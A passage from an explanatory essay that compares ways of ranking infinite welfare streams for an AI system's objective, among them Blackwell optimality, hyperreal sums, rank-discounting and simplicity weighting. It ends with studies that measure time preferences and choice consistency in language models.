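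Engineers use a closely related idea called Blackwell optimality. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines a Blackwell-optimal policy as one that is best for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy. This policy also earns the highest long-run average reward, so a designer can solve the undiscounted problem by solving a discounted one with a high enough γ.

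The threshold depends on the problem. In Jonsson's example, the first stream's discounted lead is 2/(1 + γ) − c. If c is 1.05, the second stream is better only when γ is above about 0.905. If c is 1.001, γ must be above 0.998. The threshold approaches 1 as c does, so no single discount factor works for every c. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning models, whose problems have finite horizons. It shows that any finite collection of such problems has a common threshold, and that a Blackwell-optimal policy for any of them is also optimal without discounting.

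Blackwell optimality is not fully impartial, however. A benefit of 1 this year is worth more than the same benefit next year by 1 − γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, so a Blackwell-optimal agent always chooses the earlier benefit. The limit rule ranks the two equally, because 1 − γ approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Blackwell optimality thus uses the date to break ties, which violates Finite Anonymity.

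According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), using a discount factor γ too close to 1 can in practice fail to find a Blackwell-optimal policy, because computers lack the precision to distinguish policies that differ very slightly. This matters little for an impartial objective, since the differences that vanish as γ approaches 1 concern when rewards arrive.

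### Totals that are infinite numbers

The rules so far compare streams without giving each one a total. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers to give every stream a total. The hyperreals include infinite numbers and infinitesimals (numbers above zero but smaller than every positive fraction).

An infinite list of ordinary numbers represents each hyperreal number. Ord takes a stream's running totals as the list:

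(1, 1, 1, 1, …) has the running totals 1, 2, 3, 4, …
(0, 1, 1, 1, …) has the running totals 0, 1, 2, 3, …

The first list represents an infinite number called ω. Every entry in the second list is 1 lower, so the second total is ω − 1. Similarly, (2, 2, 2, …) has a total of 2ω. Ordinary sums give the same infinity in all three cases, but here the totals for all 1s and all 2s differ by an infinite amount, and losing one person's welfare lowers the total by 1.

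Two lists can represent the same number even if they differ in places. They need to agree only on a "large" set of positions, and an ultrafilter settles which sets are large. The ultrafilters Ord uses follow these conditions:

- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets.
- Either a set or its complement (all the other positions) is large, but never both.

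The running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, …, and those of its delay are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. They differ by 1 at every odd position and agree at every even one. The first stream is better by 1 if the ultrafilter counts the set of odd positions as large, and the streams are equally good if it counts the set of even positions as large. Facts about anyone's welfare don't determine which set should count as large, and nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter of this kind, since its existence depends on the axiom of choice.

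Ord therefore accepts a claim as definitely true only if it holds for every such ultrafilter. One stream is then definitely better than another exactly when it overtakes the other. Unless we pick an ultrafilter, the hyperreal totals add no new rankings, but they do give sizes as well as rankings. Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, which for this pair would presumably give 1/2, the same answer as the limit of discounting, but nobody has yet worked out a suitable average.

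The table gives the difference between the undelayed stream and its delay under each rule.

| Rule | (1, 1, 1, …) | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Better | Unranked | Better |
| Catching-up | Better | Better | Equal |
| Long-run average | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Limit of discounting | Better by 1 | Better by 1/2 | Equal |
| Hyperreal sum | Better by 1 | Better by 1 or equal, depending on the ultrafilter | Better by 1/2^ω, an infinitesimal |

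Delays can greatly reduce a future's value under the hyperreal sum. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could live forever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer between active periods of fixed length. Ord calculates that this future may be worth only about log(ω), an infinite number but an infinitely small fraction of ω, although people usually assume that the pauses don't reduce its value. If the entries stand for dates, Ord's result follows from the method. But if the same people have the same experiences either way, it is hard to see whom the pauses harm.

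Another problem arises if infinitely many people are alive at every date. If each date has a total of ω, adding up ω such dates gives ω². But the stream (1, 3, 5, …) also has a total of ω², although it is worse at every date. Ord suggests expanding through space and time together instead of summing over one and then the other, but only sketches this solution.

### Why risk calls for more than a ranking

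Suppose an AI system can either secure (2, 2, 2, …) for certain or take a gamble that yields (3, 3, 3, …) with probability p and (0, 0, 0, …) otherwise. Every rule above that responds to permanent gains ranks the 3s above the 2s and the 2s above the 0s, but that ranking does not determine how high p must be to make the gamble worthwhile. Bostrom considers this a basic weakness of the expansion rules, because even a complete ranking of worlds would not show how much better one is than another.

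The long-run average measures how much better one future is than another. The gamble has an expected average of 3p, so the system should take it if p is above 2/3. However, the average cannot be used to weigh a permanent gain against a finite one, because it gives the finite gain a value of zero.

The limit of discounting assigns finite values to some differences between futures. For example, a 60% chance of avoiding a one-period delay to (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is worth 0.6 × 1/2, or 0.3. But permanent gains of 1 and 2 both have infinite value in the limit, so it does not distinguish between them. We can still use the limit to rank the gamble if we first calculate the expected welfare at each date, as Jonsson does with rewards.

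The hyperreal sum measures the size of both kinds of difference. The gamble is worth 3pω and the safe option 2ω, and an extra 5 units of welfare for one person adds 5 to either. The method is less reliable for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. It can give such a gamble an infinite value even when every possible prize is finite. An agent could then give up a guaranteed infinite good for the gamble, knowing that it would regret the choice whatever prize it won.

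Tarsney and Wilkinson report a proof by Wilkinson that two principles for ranking risky prospects can conflict when there are infinitely many people. The first is that a prospect is better if everyone's expected welfare is higher, and the second is that it is better if its outcome is better however chance turns out. When they conflict, no ranking method can satisfy both.

In one example, people belong to groups of 3, 9, 27 and so on, each three times as large as the one before. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. If this takes n tosses, everyone in group n loses 1 and everyone in group n + 1 gains 0.4.

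| First tails | Who loses 1 | Who gains 0.4 | Change in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 3 people | 9 people | +0.6 |
| Toss 2 | 9 people | 27 people | +1.8 |
| Toss 3 | 27 people | 81 people | +5.4 |

The total rises in every case. But a member of the second group has a one-in-two chance of gaining 0.4 and a one-in-four chance of losing 1, so their expected change is 0.2 − 0.25, or −0.05. Everyone else's expected change is also negative. A system that calculates expected welfare person by person would not toss the coin, while one that evaluates whole outcomes first would. Capping each person's welfare does not resolve this conflict, since nobody gains or loses more than 1, and the designers have to decide which calculation comes first.

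### When only a finite part can be affected

Many choices don't raise these problems. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend their method of adding up differences person by person to uncertain outcomes. For each person and each welfare level, they multiply the level by the difference the choice makes to the probability that the person has it. They then add up the results, provided that the total is the same whatever the order of addition.

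Summing the differences an action makes to each possible being's prospects lets an agent ignore beings whose lives it may affect without changing their prospects. If chance fluctuations keep producing life forever, our actions today could affect which beings appear, but nobody can predict how. Each possible being therefore has the same probability of a good life whichever option we choose, and adds zero to the sum.

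The argument that an agent may reason as if only a finite part of the world existed then runs as follows.

1. The agent's options give different prospects to only finitely many people.
2. Everyone else contributes zero to the comparison.
3. What remains is a finite sum, so if each of these people has a finite expected welfare, the agent can compare its options by ordinary expected value.

The first premise fails if an AI system has predictable effects that never end. Even a very slight change in the probability of something lasting forever is enough. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention future civilisations that might create new universes, or build computers that run infinitely many minds. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive this century also makes those futures more likely. Tarsney and Wilkinson think a choice of breakfast probably has no such effect, but decisions about humanity's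 survival or its lasting institutions may well have one. People would most want a powerful system's objective to work for those decisions.

Some infinite effects are still easy to evaluate. If an action raises the probability of an infinite happy population from 50% to 51%, the differences sum to positive infinity regardless of the order in which they are added, so the action is better. If it instead makes everyone in such a population slightly more likely to have welfare 2 and less likely to have welfare 1, the sum contains both infinite gains and infinite losses. Measuring each person's welfare from a baseline of 1 removes the losses.

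Other cases have no clear answer. Suppose the action makes it one percentage point more likely that an infinite population will exist with welfare levels 1, −1, 1, −1, …. Adding up the differences person by person gives no result. Discounting and then letting the discount rate approach zero values the change at +0.005 in this order, but at −0.005 if we list an unhappy person first. So unless there is a reason to put one person before another, we can't tell whether the action is good or bad.

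Suppose a system can influence whether an endless society has the welfare levels (2, 6, 2, 6, …) or the more equal (3, 4, 3, 4, …). If the entries represent successive dates, the first stream overtakes the second and has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if they represent people in no particular order, the person-by-person method cannot rank the two outcomes.

Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that their view is fanatical about clear infinite improvements. They think that if the best versions of the view left most real decisions unranked, we would have good reason to abandon it. They also discuss the alternative of ignoring very small probabilities, which would remove most of the speculative cases, but they consider its drawbacks worse than those of the infinite theories.

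### Dates that depend on the observer

Ordering people by date resolves some of these cases, but under the theory of relativity there is no single correct set of dates. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much time passes between two events, and sometimes about which came first. None of them is mistaken, since no experiment can show who is really at rest.

In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson imagines a planet called Erid, where happy people are born at regular intervals forever. A visit from a passing spacecraft would slightly disturb the planet's motion without changing anyone's life, so the outcomes with and without the visit should be equally good.

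Rules that follow welfare through time do not treat the two futures equally. Suppose Erid has one birth a year by its own clocks, and the visit sets the planet moving at four-fifths of the speed of light. An observer at rest relative to the undisturbed planet would measure 20 months between births on the moving one. By that observer's calendar, the undisturbed planet's total welfare overtakes the moving planet's, and its average per year is higher. An observer travelling with the moving planet would find the reverse.

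Discounting by date has the same problem as discounting by distance. At 1% a year, the first observer values the undisturbed planet's future at about 100 lives and the moving planet's at about 60, while the second values them at about 60 and 100. Two copies of an AI system could therefore disagree about which outcome is better.

At ordinary speeds, though, discounting does much better than the undiscounted rules. Suppose the visit changes the planet's speed by 30 kilometres a second, roughly the Earth's speed around the Sun. With discounting at 1% a year, the two futures differ by about half a millionth of a life. Under overtaking, the moving planet falls one birth behind after about 200 million years, and the gap grows forever. Any difference in speed is enough to produce opposite rankings.

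Wilkinson rejects two simple repairs. The first lets the ranking depend on the speed of whoever is judging, but then an agent could make an outcome better just by speeding up. The second counts one outcome as better only when observers at every speed agree, but that rule could not rank even the two versions of Erid.

His own solution uses a measure of separation on which all observers agree. If time is in years and distance in light years, it is the size of

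(difference in position)² − (difference in time)²

The rule starts from a point in spacetime and adds up the differences in welfare within a growing separation from it. Births on the two versions of Erid then cancel in pairs, so the outcomes are equally good. An earlier proposal of this kind failed because a region within a fixed separation can extend forever and contain infinitely many people. Wilkinson avoids this by starting from a point in the agent's past. The agent's actions can then affect only a finite part of each region, and the outcomes are the same everywhere else. He expects versions of the rule to work in most realistic curved spacetimes, but has not proved it.

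The repaired rule still ranks outcomes by where welfare occurs. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that Weak Pareto cannot hold both for people and for points in spacetime, so the rule will sometimes favour an outcome that is worse for everyone in it. Adding up differences person by person avoids the problem of relativity because it uses no dates, but it leaves more endless effects unranked.

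## Weighting people by rank or by simplicity instead of by date

Rules without weights can treat people equally, but they leave many endless futures unranked. Discounting by date gives every bounded stream a finite value but favours people who live earlier. A designer could instead weight people by how badly off they are, or by how easily a computer program can locate them.

### Counting from the worst off upward

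Zuber and Asheim (2010), in *Justifying Social Discounting*, list people from the worst off upward and apply exponential weights to their places in the list. They call this rank-discounted utilitarianism. Let x[1] be the lowest welfare level in a stream, x[2] the next lowest, and so on. With a factor β between 0 and 1, the score is

(1 − β) × (x[1] + βx[2] + β²x[3] + …)

Multiplying by 1 − β makes the weights add up to 1. With β = 0.5, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The stream (1, 0, 1, 1, …) becomes the list (0, 1, 1, 1, …), which scores 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.5. The table compares this with applying the same weights to dates.

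| Stream | Weights on dates | Weights on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 1, …) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1, …) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 in tenth place, 1 everywhere else | 0.999 | 0.5 |

If welfare never falls over time, ordering people by date also orders them from the worst off upward, so weighting by rank gives the same score as ordinary discounting.

Some streams can't be put into such a list. In (1, 0, 0, 0, …), the person with 1 would have to come after infinitely many people with 0. Zuber and Asheim therefore list only the people whose values are below the stream's limit inferior. If there are finitely many of them, the limit inferior fills the remaining places. The stream (3, 1, 2, 2, 2, …) becomes (1, 2, 2, 2, …) and scores 1.5, as it would if the 3 were 300.

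Asheim and colleagues also define the same score as the lowest total that reorderings of the stream reach or approach when each is discounted by date. For (1, 0, 1, 1, …), the lowest total is 0.5, reached by putting the 0 first. For (1, 0, 0, …), moving the 1 further back brings the total as close to 0 as we like, so the score is 0. The rule satisfies Strong Anonymity because a stream and any permutation of it have the same reorderings, and therefore the same score.

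The rule uses an explicit formula to give every bounded stream a finite score. It can do this because it gives up Strong Pareto, except among streams in which everyone can be listed from the worst off upward.

### Discounting as a dislike of inequality

The philosopher John Rawls observed that adding up welfare without discounting may demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the benefit of richer ones. He thought discounting by date partly corrects this but has no ethical appeal of its own. Rank-discounting protects a poor generation because it is poor. When later people are richer, they come later in the ranking from worst off to best off, so they get less weight.

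Zuber and Asheim work out what this does to the discount rate for goods. With δ = −ln β, the rate between generation 1 and generation t is approximately

δ × (rank of generation t − rank of generation 1) / (t − 1) + ηg

If every generation is better off than the one before, the fraction equals 1 and the formula is the Ramsey rule. But if generation 1 is fifth from the bottom and generation 4 is second from the bottom, the fraction is −1. The growth term is also negative, because generation 4 consumes less than generation 1, so the whole discount rate is negative.

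In this formula, δ measures how much the evaluator dislikes inequality. Zuber and Asheim conclude that an evaluator who strongly dislikes inequality should support Nordhaus's gradual climate policy if future generations will be richer despite climate change. If climate change will make them poorer, the same evaluator should want stronger action than Stern recommended.

The formula applies only to generations whose welfare is below the limit inferior, so it covers a decline that ends in recovery. If welfare keeps falling towards some level forever, every generation is above the limit inferior and no single generation has any weight.

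The rule also avoids the dictatorship of the present. It scores 240 years at 0.6 followed by 0 forever as 0, and 240 years at 0.5 followed by 1 forever as above 0.5. However, a billion good years followed by 0 forever would also score 0.

How steeply the weights should fall depends on what is being ranked. Zuber and Asheim rank generations. If an AI system ranked individual people and reduced the weight by 1% per place, the 461 worst-off people would have 99% of the total weight. The reduction would have to be less than a ten-millionth of a percent per place for the billionth person from the bottom to count half as much as the worst-off person.

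### Gains that count for nothing

Under rank-discounting, (1, 0, 0, 0, …) is only as good as (0, 0, 0, 0, …). The same is true of (1, 0, 1, 0, …), in which half the people are better off, and of (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …), in which everyone is better off.

A different formula would not help much. Asheim and colleagues prove that under Strong Anonymity and three other conditions, a gain to one person can count only if that person was below the limit inferior. The other conditions are that raising welfare never makes a stream worse, that the ranking is continuous, and that taking from a richer person to help a poorer one does no harm if the richer person loses little enough. Compare these two streams:

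(1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 3/4, 1/4, 4/5, 1/5, …)
(2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 3/4, 1/4, 4/5, 1/5, …)

Only the first person differs, and is better off in the lower stream. But we can reorder the upper stream into

(2/3, 3/4, 1/3, 4/5, 1/3, 5/6, 1/4, …)

The first person takes the second person's 2/3, the second takes the fourth's 3/4, and so on through the rising levels. The first person's original 1/3 goes to the third person, whose own 1/3 goes to the fifth, and so on through the falling levels. Everyone has at least as much as in the lower stream. The upper stream must therefore be at least as good as the lower one, and the gain from 1/3 to 2/3 counts for nothing.

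If we assume continuity, the same is true of any gain between the limit inferior and the limit superior, which is the highest level that infinitely many people come arbitrarily close to. For gains above the limit superior, the proof uses the transfer condition.

1. Take a very well-off person and someone at the limit superior. Lower the second person to the limit inferior and give the first a small gain. Because this reverses an acceptable transfer, it can't be an improvement.
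2. Raise the second person back to the limit superior. This counts for nothing, because the gain lies between the two limits.
3. Repeat these steps. The well-off person's welfare rises as far as we like, though no step is an improvement.

Without the condition about transfers, a rule could rank people from the best off downward and respond only to gains at the top.

### Why more people never help

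Asheim and colleagues also require that if adding one person at some welfare level is acceptable, so is adding infinitely many at that level. They then prove that adding people to an infinite population can never improve it, whether or not the added lives are worth living. With β = 0.5, the population (0, 1, 1, 1, …) scores 0.5. Adding someone with welfare 0.5 makes it (0, 0.5, 1, 1, …) and lowers the score to 0.375, because everyone better off than the newcomer moves to a rank with less weight. Adding someone with welfare 1 or 100 instead leaves the score at 0.5.

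Under the rules of Asheim and colleagues, a larger population at a given date has no value in itself. They see this as an advantage because it avoids Parfit's repugnant conclusion for the number of people alive at one time. That conclusion is that a huge population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives.

This result means that an AI system could raise its score by preventing the births of people who would have good lives but whose welfare would fall below the limit inferior. Its score would also stay the same if only one in a million of the people existed, as long as infinitely many remained at the same welfare levels as before.

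Strong Anonymity alone has a similar consequence for suffering. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith imagines adding infinitely many people with welfare −1 to a world that already has infinitely many people at −1. The collection of welfare levels stays the same, so the principle implies that the addition makes nothing worse. Carlsmith objects that nobody should casually lean against a button that creates another infinity of suffering people every second.

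Asheim and colleagues admit that these results may seem hard to accept, and that critics can take them as evidence against Strong Anonymity. They recommend that climate policy focus on avoiding future lives with low welfare.

### When past people drop out of the ranking

Rank-discounting can also make an agent break its plans. Suppose the first person's welfare is 4, and the agent can choose between two ways of treating the next two people. With β = 0.5, the scores are:

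| When the agent compares the options | (4, 2, 8, 20, 20, …) | (4, 3, 5, 20, 20, …) |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 5.5 | 5.625 |
| Second period, ignoring the first person | 8 | 7.75 |

The agent plans to follow the more equal option and then abandons it. In the first period, the first person ranks between the other two, so the third person has a quarter of the second person's weight. Once the first person drops out, the third person has half of the second person's weight.

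The agent can stick to its plan if it keeps past people in the ranking, but then it needs to know how well off they were. Asheim and colleagues cite an estimate that about 15 people have ever lived for each person alive now.

The problem doesn't arise in the two growth models that Zuber and Asheim study. There the best plans never let welfare fall, so past generations are never better off than later ones, and dropping them changes all the remaining weights by the same factor. Zuber and Asheim warn that the rule may be inconsistent elsewhere. The rule is also incompatible with the usual step-by-step methods of planning under uncertainty, which reinforcement learning relies on.

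### Lauwers's objection

Lauwers objects that the rule ignores how often each welfare level occurs. If a block of levels repeats forever, the score depends only on the lowest level in the block. The stream (0, 9, 9, 9, 0, 9, 9, 9, …) therefore scores 0, the same as if everyone had 0.

For streams that settle around finitely many levels, Lauwers suggests instead weighting each level by the long-run share of generations near it, so this stream could score 3/4 × 9, or 6.75. A further rule that satisfies Strong Pareto can break ties.

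The alternative fits common sense much better when the entries are successive generations. But it calculates the shares from the order of the entries, so it violates Strong Anonymity, and it can't score a stream whose shares do not converge. Lauwers does not raise this kind of objection to rank-discounting when welfare never falls.

### Ranking without discounting

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber develop another rule, Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism, in *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity* (2024). It uses the same list from the worst off upward but does not discount the places in it. To compare two streams, it subtracts the second stream's list from the first's, place by place, and adds up the differences. The first stream is at least as good as the second if the sum is zero or more, possibly infinite, and is the same whatever order the differences are added in.

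For example, (0, 4, 5, 5, …) and (2, 2, 5, 5, …) are equally good under the newer rule, since their differences, −2 and 2, sum to zero. Rank-discounting with β = 0.5 gives them 2.25 and 2.75, so it ranks the more equal stream higher. A designer who wants to favour the worse off under the newer rule can transform the welfare levels before adding them, such as by taking square roots.

Without discounting, the rule leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Asheim and colleagues construct two rising streams that alternate in which is higher. The differences between them fall into groups with sums of 1/3, −1/4, 1/5, −1/6 and so on. The total depends on the order in which the differences are added, so the rule ranks neither stream as at least as good as the other.

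The rule also always ranks the stream with the higher limit inferior above the other. It would allow a million people to have welfare of −1,000 if everyone after them had 1.01 instead of 1. Rank-discounting with β = 0.5 would not allow this, because the million people would get almost all the weight.

Asheim and colleagues test their rule in a growth model like Ramsey's, where each generation inherits some capital, consumes part of what it produces, and leaves the rest to the next generation. Suppose capital of k produces 2√k, and each generation's welfare equals its consumption. The highest welfare that can last forever is 1. It requires capital of 1, which produces 2, so each generation can consume 1 and leave 1.

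If the first generation inherits 0.25, it produces 1. It could consume 0.75 and leave 0.25, and every later generation could do the same. Or it could consume nothing and leave 1:

(0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, …)
(0, 1, 1, 1, …)

Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism chooses the lower stream. That stream's total shortfall from a permanent level of 1 is 1, and no possible plan has a smaller one. Rank-discounting with β = 0.5 chooses the upper stream, which scores 0.75 against 0.5. If we take square roots before adding, Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism no longer requires the first generation to consume nothing. It prefers (0.2, 0.78, 1, 1, …), which is also possible, to (0, 1, 1, 1, …).

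Asheim and colleagues prove that a best plan always exists in their model. If the economy starts with no more capital than the highest lasting level of welfare requires, welfare never falls under the best plan, and no generation could gain without another losing. With more capital than that, the rule can rank a wasteful plan as high as the same plan without the waste. A first generation that inherits 2.25 can produce 3, consume 2 and leave 1. If it throws away half of its consumption, the rule ranks the outcome just as high, because the lost welfare was above the limit inferior.

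They reply that this insensitivity does little harm in productive economies, where a good plan raises welfare towards the highest sustainable level. The reply is reasonable for one society planning its own growth, but it doesn't apply to an objective that also counts people elsewhere, whose welfare no plan can raise.

### Weighting people by simplicity

Another approach gives more weight to people who are easier to locate. A person's weight is 1/2ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that picks them out in a chosen programming language. Carlsmith calls this simplicity-weighted utilitarianism. He had heard of it in conversation but could not find it written up. It is closely related to UDASSA, a theory that uses such weights for the probability of being a particular observer in an infinite world.

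The weights have a finite sum if no complete program is the beginning of another. If a coin toss decides each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of n bits is 1/2ⁿ. Any sequence of tosses begins with at most one complete program, so these chances add up to at most 1.

Carlsmith illustrates the idea with an infinite line of rooms numbered in binary, and gives a room whose number has d digits a weight of 1/2^(d+1). But these weights have an infinite sum, because there are two two-digit numbers, four three-digit numbers, eight four-digit numbers and so on, and each group adds another 1/4. The digits alone don't show where a number ends. We can fix this by adding a bit after each digit to mark whether another follows. A number with d digits then takes 2d bits, and its room gets a weight of 1/4^d.

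| Rooms | Binary numbers | Weight of each room | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 10, 11 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 4–7 | 100 to 111 | 1/64 | 1/16 |
| 8–15 | 1000 to 1111 | 1/256 | 1/32 |

The total is 3/4. Using the shortest programs would give some distant rooms much more weight than this code does. For example, a short program can print 10¹⁰⁰, so someone in room 10¹⁰⁰ would count for far more than almost all of their neighbours.

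Carlsmith's main objection is that the weights are unequal even when only a few people exist. Under the corrected code, four happy people in rooms 0 to 3 are worth 2,560 times as much as the same four people in rooms 100 to 103. A system with this objective would use a lot of resources to move them. It would also accept infinite suffering in exchange for a finite benefit. If everyone from room 4 onwards has welfare −1, the total loss is 1/8, and one person with welfare 1 in room 0 outweighs it. Any positive weights with a finite sum allow such trades, including weights that discount by date.

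Weighting people this way still requires a cap on welfare, because welfare could otherwise grow as fast as the weights shrink. Carlsmith discusses the reply that we should weight momentary experiences instead of people, since an experience may not be able to contain unlimited pleasure, but considers this a dodge and doubts that we know how much pleasure an experience can contain.

The choice of programming language is arbitrary too. If a 100-bit program can translate one language into another, a person's weight in the two languages can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. One could even design a language that picks out a favourite person with a single bit, giving that person a weight of 1/2.

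Finally, no program can calculate these weights in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that locates a person, a system would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time before they locate the person, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The system could keep searching for shorter programs and raise its estimate of the person's weight whenever it found one. But it could not know in general when to stop searching, so how much it valued someone could depend on how much computing time it had.

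### Helping someone now or someone later

Suppose an AI system can raise one person's welfare by 1 today or help someone else 100 years from now. One of them has welfare 2, the other has 6, and everyone else has 10. The table shows how large the later person's gain must be to count as much as a gain of 1 today. For simplicity weighting, it uses the code above to locate people by year, with today as year 1.

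| Rule | Badly off person now, better-off person later | Better-off person now, badly off person later | Either case, if infinitely many others have 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting by date at 1% a year | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Rank-discounting with β = 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Neither gain counts |
| Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism | 1 | 1 | Neither gain counts |
| Simplicity weighting | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

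Only rank-discounting favours whichever person is worse off. Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism would do the same if it transformed welfare levels first. Simplicity weighting and discounting by date favour the person alive today in both cases, though the figure of 4,096 would change with the language.

The last column shows a serious problem for an objective that counts everyone in an infinite universe. If infinitely many people elsewhere are as badly off as anyone can be, the limit inferior is the lowest possible level. Both rank-based rules then give no weight to anything the system does for a finite number of people, and Bostrom's infinitarian paralysis returns. Designers could avoid this by ranking only the finitely many people the system can affect. But under rank-discounting, a person's weight would then depend on who else the system could affect.

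## Time preferences measured in language models

Designers could choose any of the rules compared so far. Training may also give language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a preference for sooner or later rewards. Researchers usually test for this as psychologists do with people, by offering a choice between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, but the results depend heavily on how they ask.

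### Hyperbolic curves in larger models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and another amount, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, they estimated the amount at which the model would be equally likely to choose either option. If that amount was $2,000, money at that delay had a weight of 1/2.

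They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these weights and measured the average error of each. The two curves can differ greatly. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year. To wait five years, it would need $32,000 if it discounted exponentially but only $6,000 if it discounted hyperbolically. The weights for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, followed the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly.

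The hyperbolic curve tended to fit better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a correlation of −0.58 between the score and the curve's error. The correlation for the exponential curve was 0.09, which is weak support for the paper's statement that exponential fits get worse in larger models. The comparison also leaves out models whose answers formed no consistent curve.

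The hyperbolic shape of larger models' discount curves doesn't by itself show that they give considerable weight to the future, although Mazeika and colleagues infer this from it. A hyperbolic discounter who is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a month gives money five years away 1.6% of the weight of money now, while an exponential discounter at 3% a year gives it 86%.

### Patient on one test and impatient on another

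Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave four models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience in people. It has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. The answers are used to estimate k in the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay in days and a higher k means more impatience. For the human control group in an earlier study, k was 0.013, so a sum lost half its value when delayed by 77 days. For Claude and Gemini, k was 0.0016, so the same loss took a delay of 625 days.

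The paper reports that the models' discount rates were 3 to 8 times lower than those of the human controls. The factor of 3 matches the result for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, when it was playing a heroin patient. Without that role, the four models' rates were 5 to 8 times lower. These rates are still high by the standards of public policy. With k at 0.0016, money a year away keeps 63% of its value, compared with 97% at the British government's rate of 3.5%.

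Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried a second method on the two Qwen models. They kept each question's immediate sum and delay the same and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model changed its choice.

| | k from the questionnaire | Questions with a switching point | Median k from the switching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
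| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | – | – |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both looked more patient than people on the questionnaire but less patient when the later sum varied. Asking Qwen3-4B to reason before answering made it even less patient. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week because immediate money could be useful. When playing a heroin patient, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, even though it gave almost the same reasons for taking the money today. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, explaining that waiting might help with impulse control.

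### Payments that arrive after the deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested 30 models on an investment decision, using 960 prompts for each. The models could choose $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts stated a time horizon, the date by which the result would count. When the horizon was one, two or five years, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

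| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Most models with about four billion parameters or fewer chose the late payment more than half the time, but the large commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. The results near 50% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reflect the order of the options rather than indecision, since swapping the order over these horizons changed its answer at least 94% of the time.

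Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models passed by following the crude rule "under ten years, take the short-term option" without working out which payment could arrive. The table cannot show this, because the larger payment always came after exactly ten years and a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. Moving that payment to year seven would distinguish the two explanations.

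When the prompt gave no time horizon, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88%. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 62% of the time, but its choice depended heavily on the order of the options. It chose the later payment every time that option was listed second and only 23% of the time when it was listed first, so the 62% is weak evidence of a preference for waiting. For some models, changing the framing, for example from a personal choice to a committee's, could shift the share choosing the later payment by more than 20 percentage points.

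A model's consistent preference for $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months reveals little about its discount rate, because anyone who discounts money at less than about 18% a year should make the same choice.

### Choices that follow no orderly pattern

If a model discounts at all, it should choose a longer wait only for a larger premium. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparks of Rationality* with sums of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. They estimated how the chance of choosing the later sum depended on the length of the wait and the percentage gained by waiting. Most of the small and medium-sized open models they tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, did not show the expected pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the required premium even fell as the wait grew. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern most clearly, but its discounting changed when the researchers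 switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

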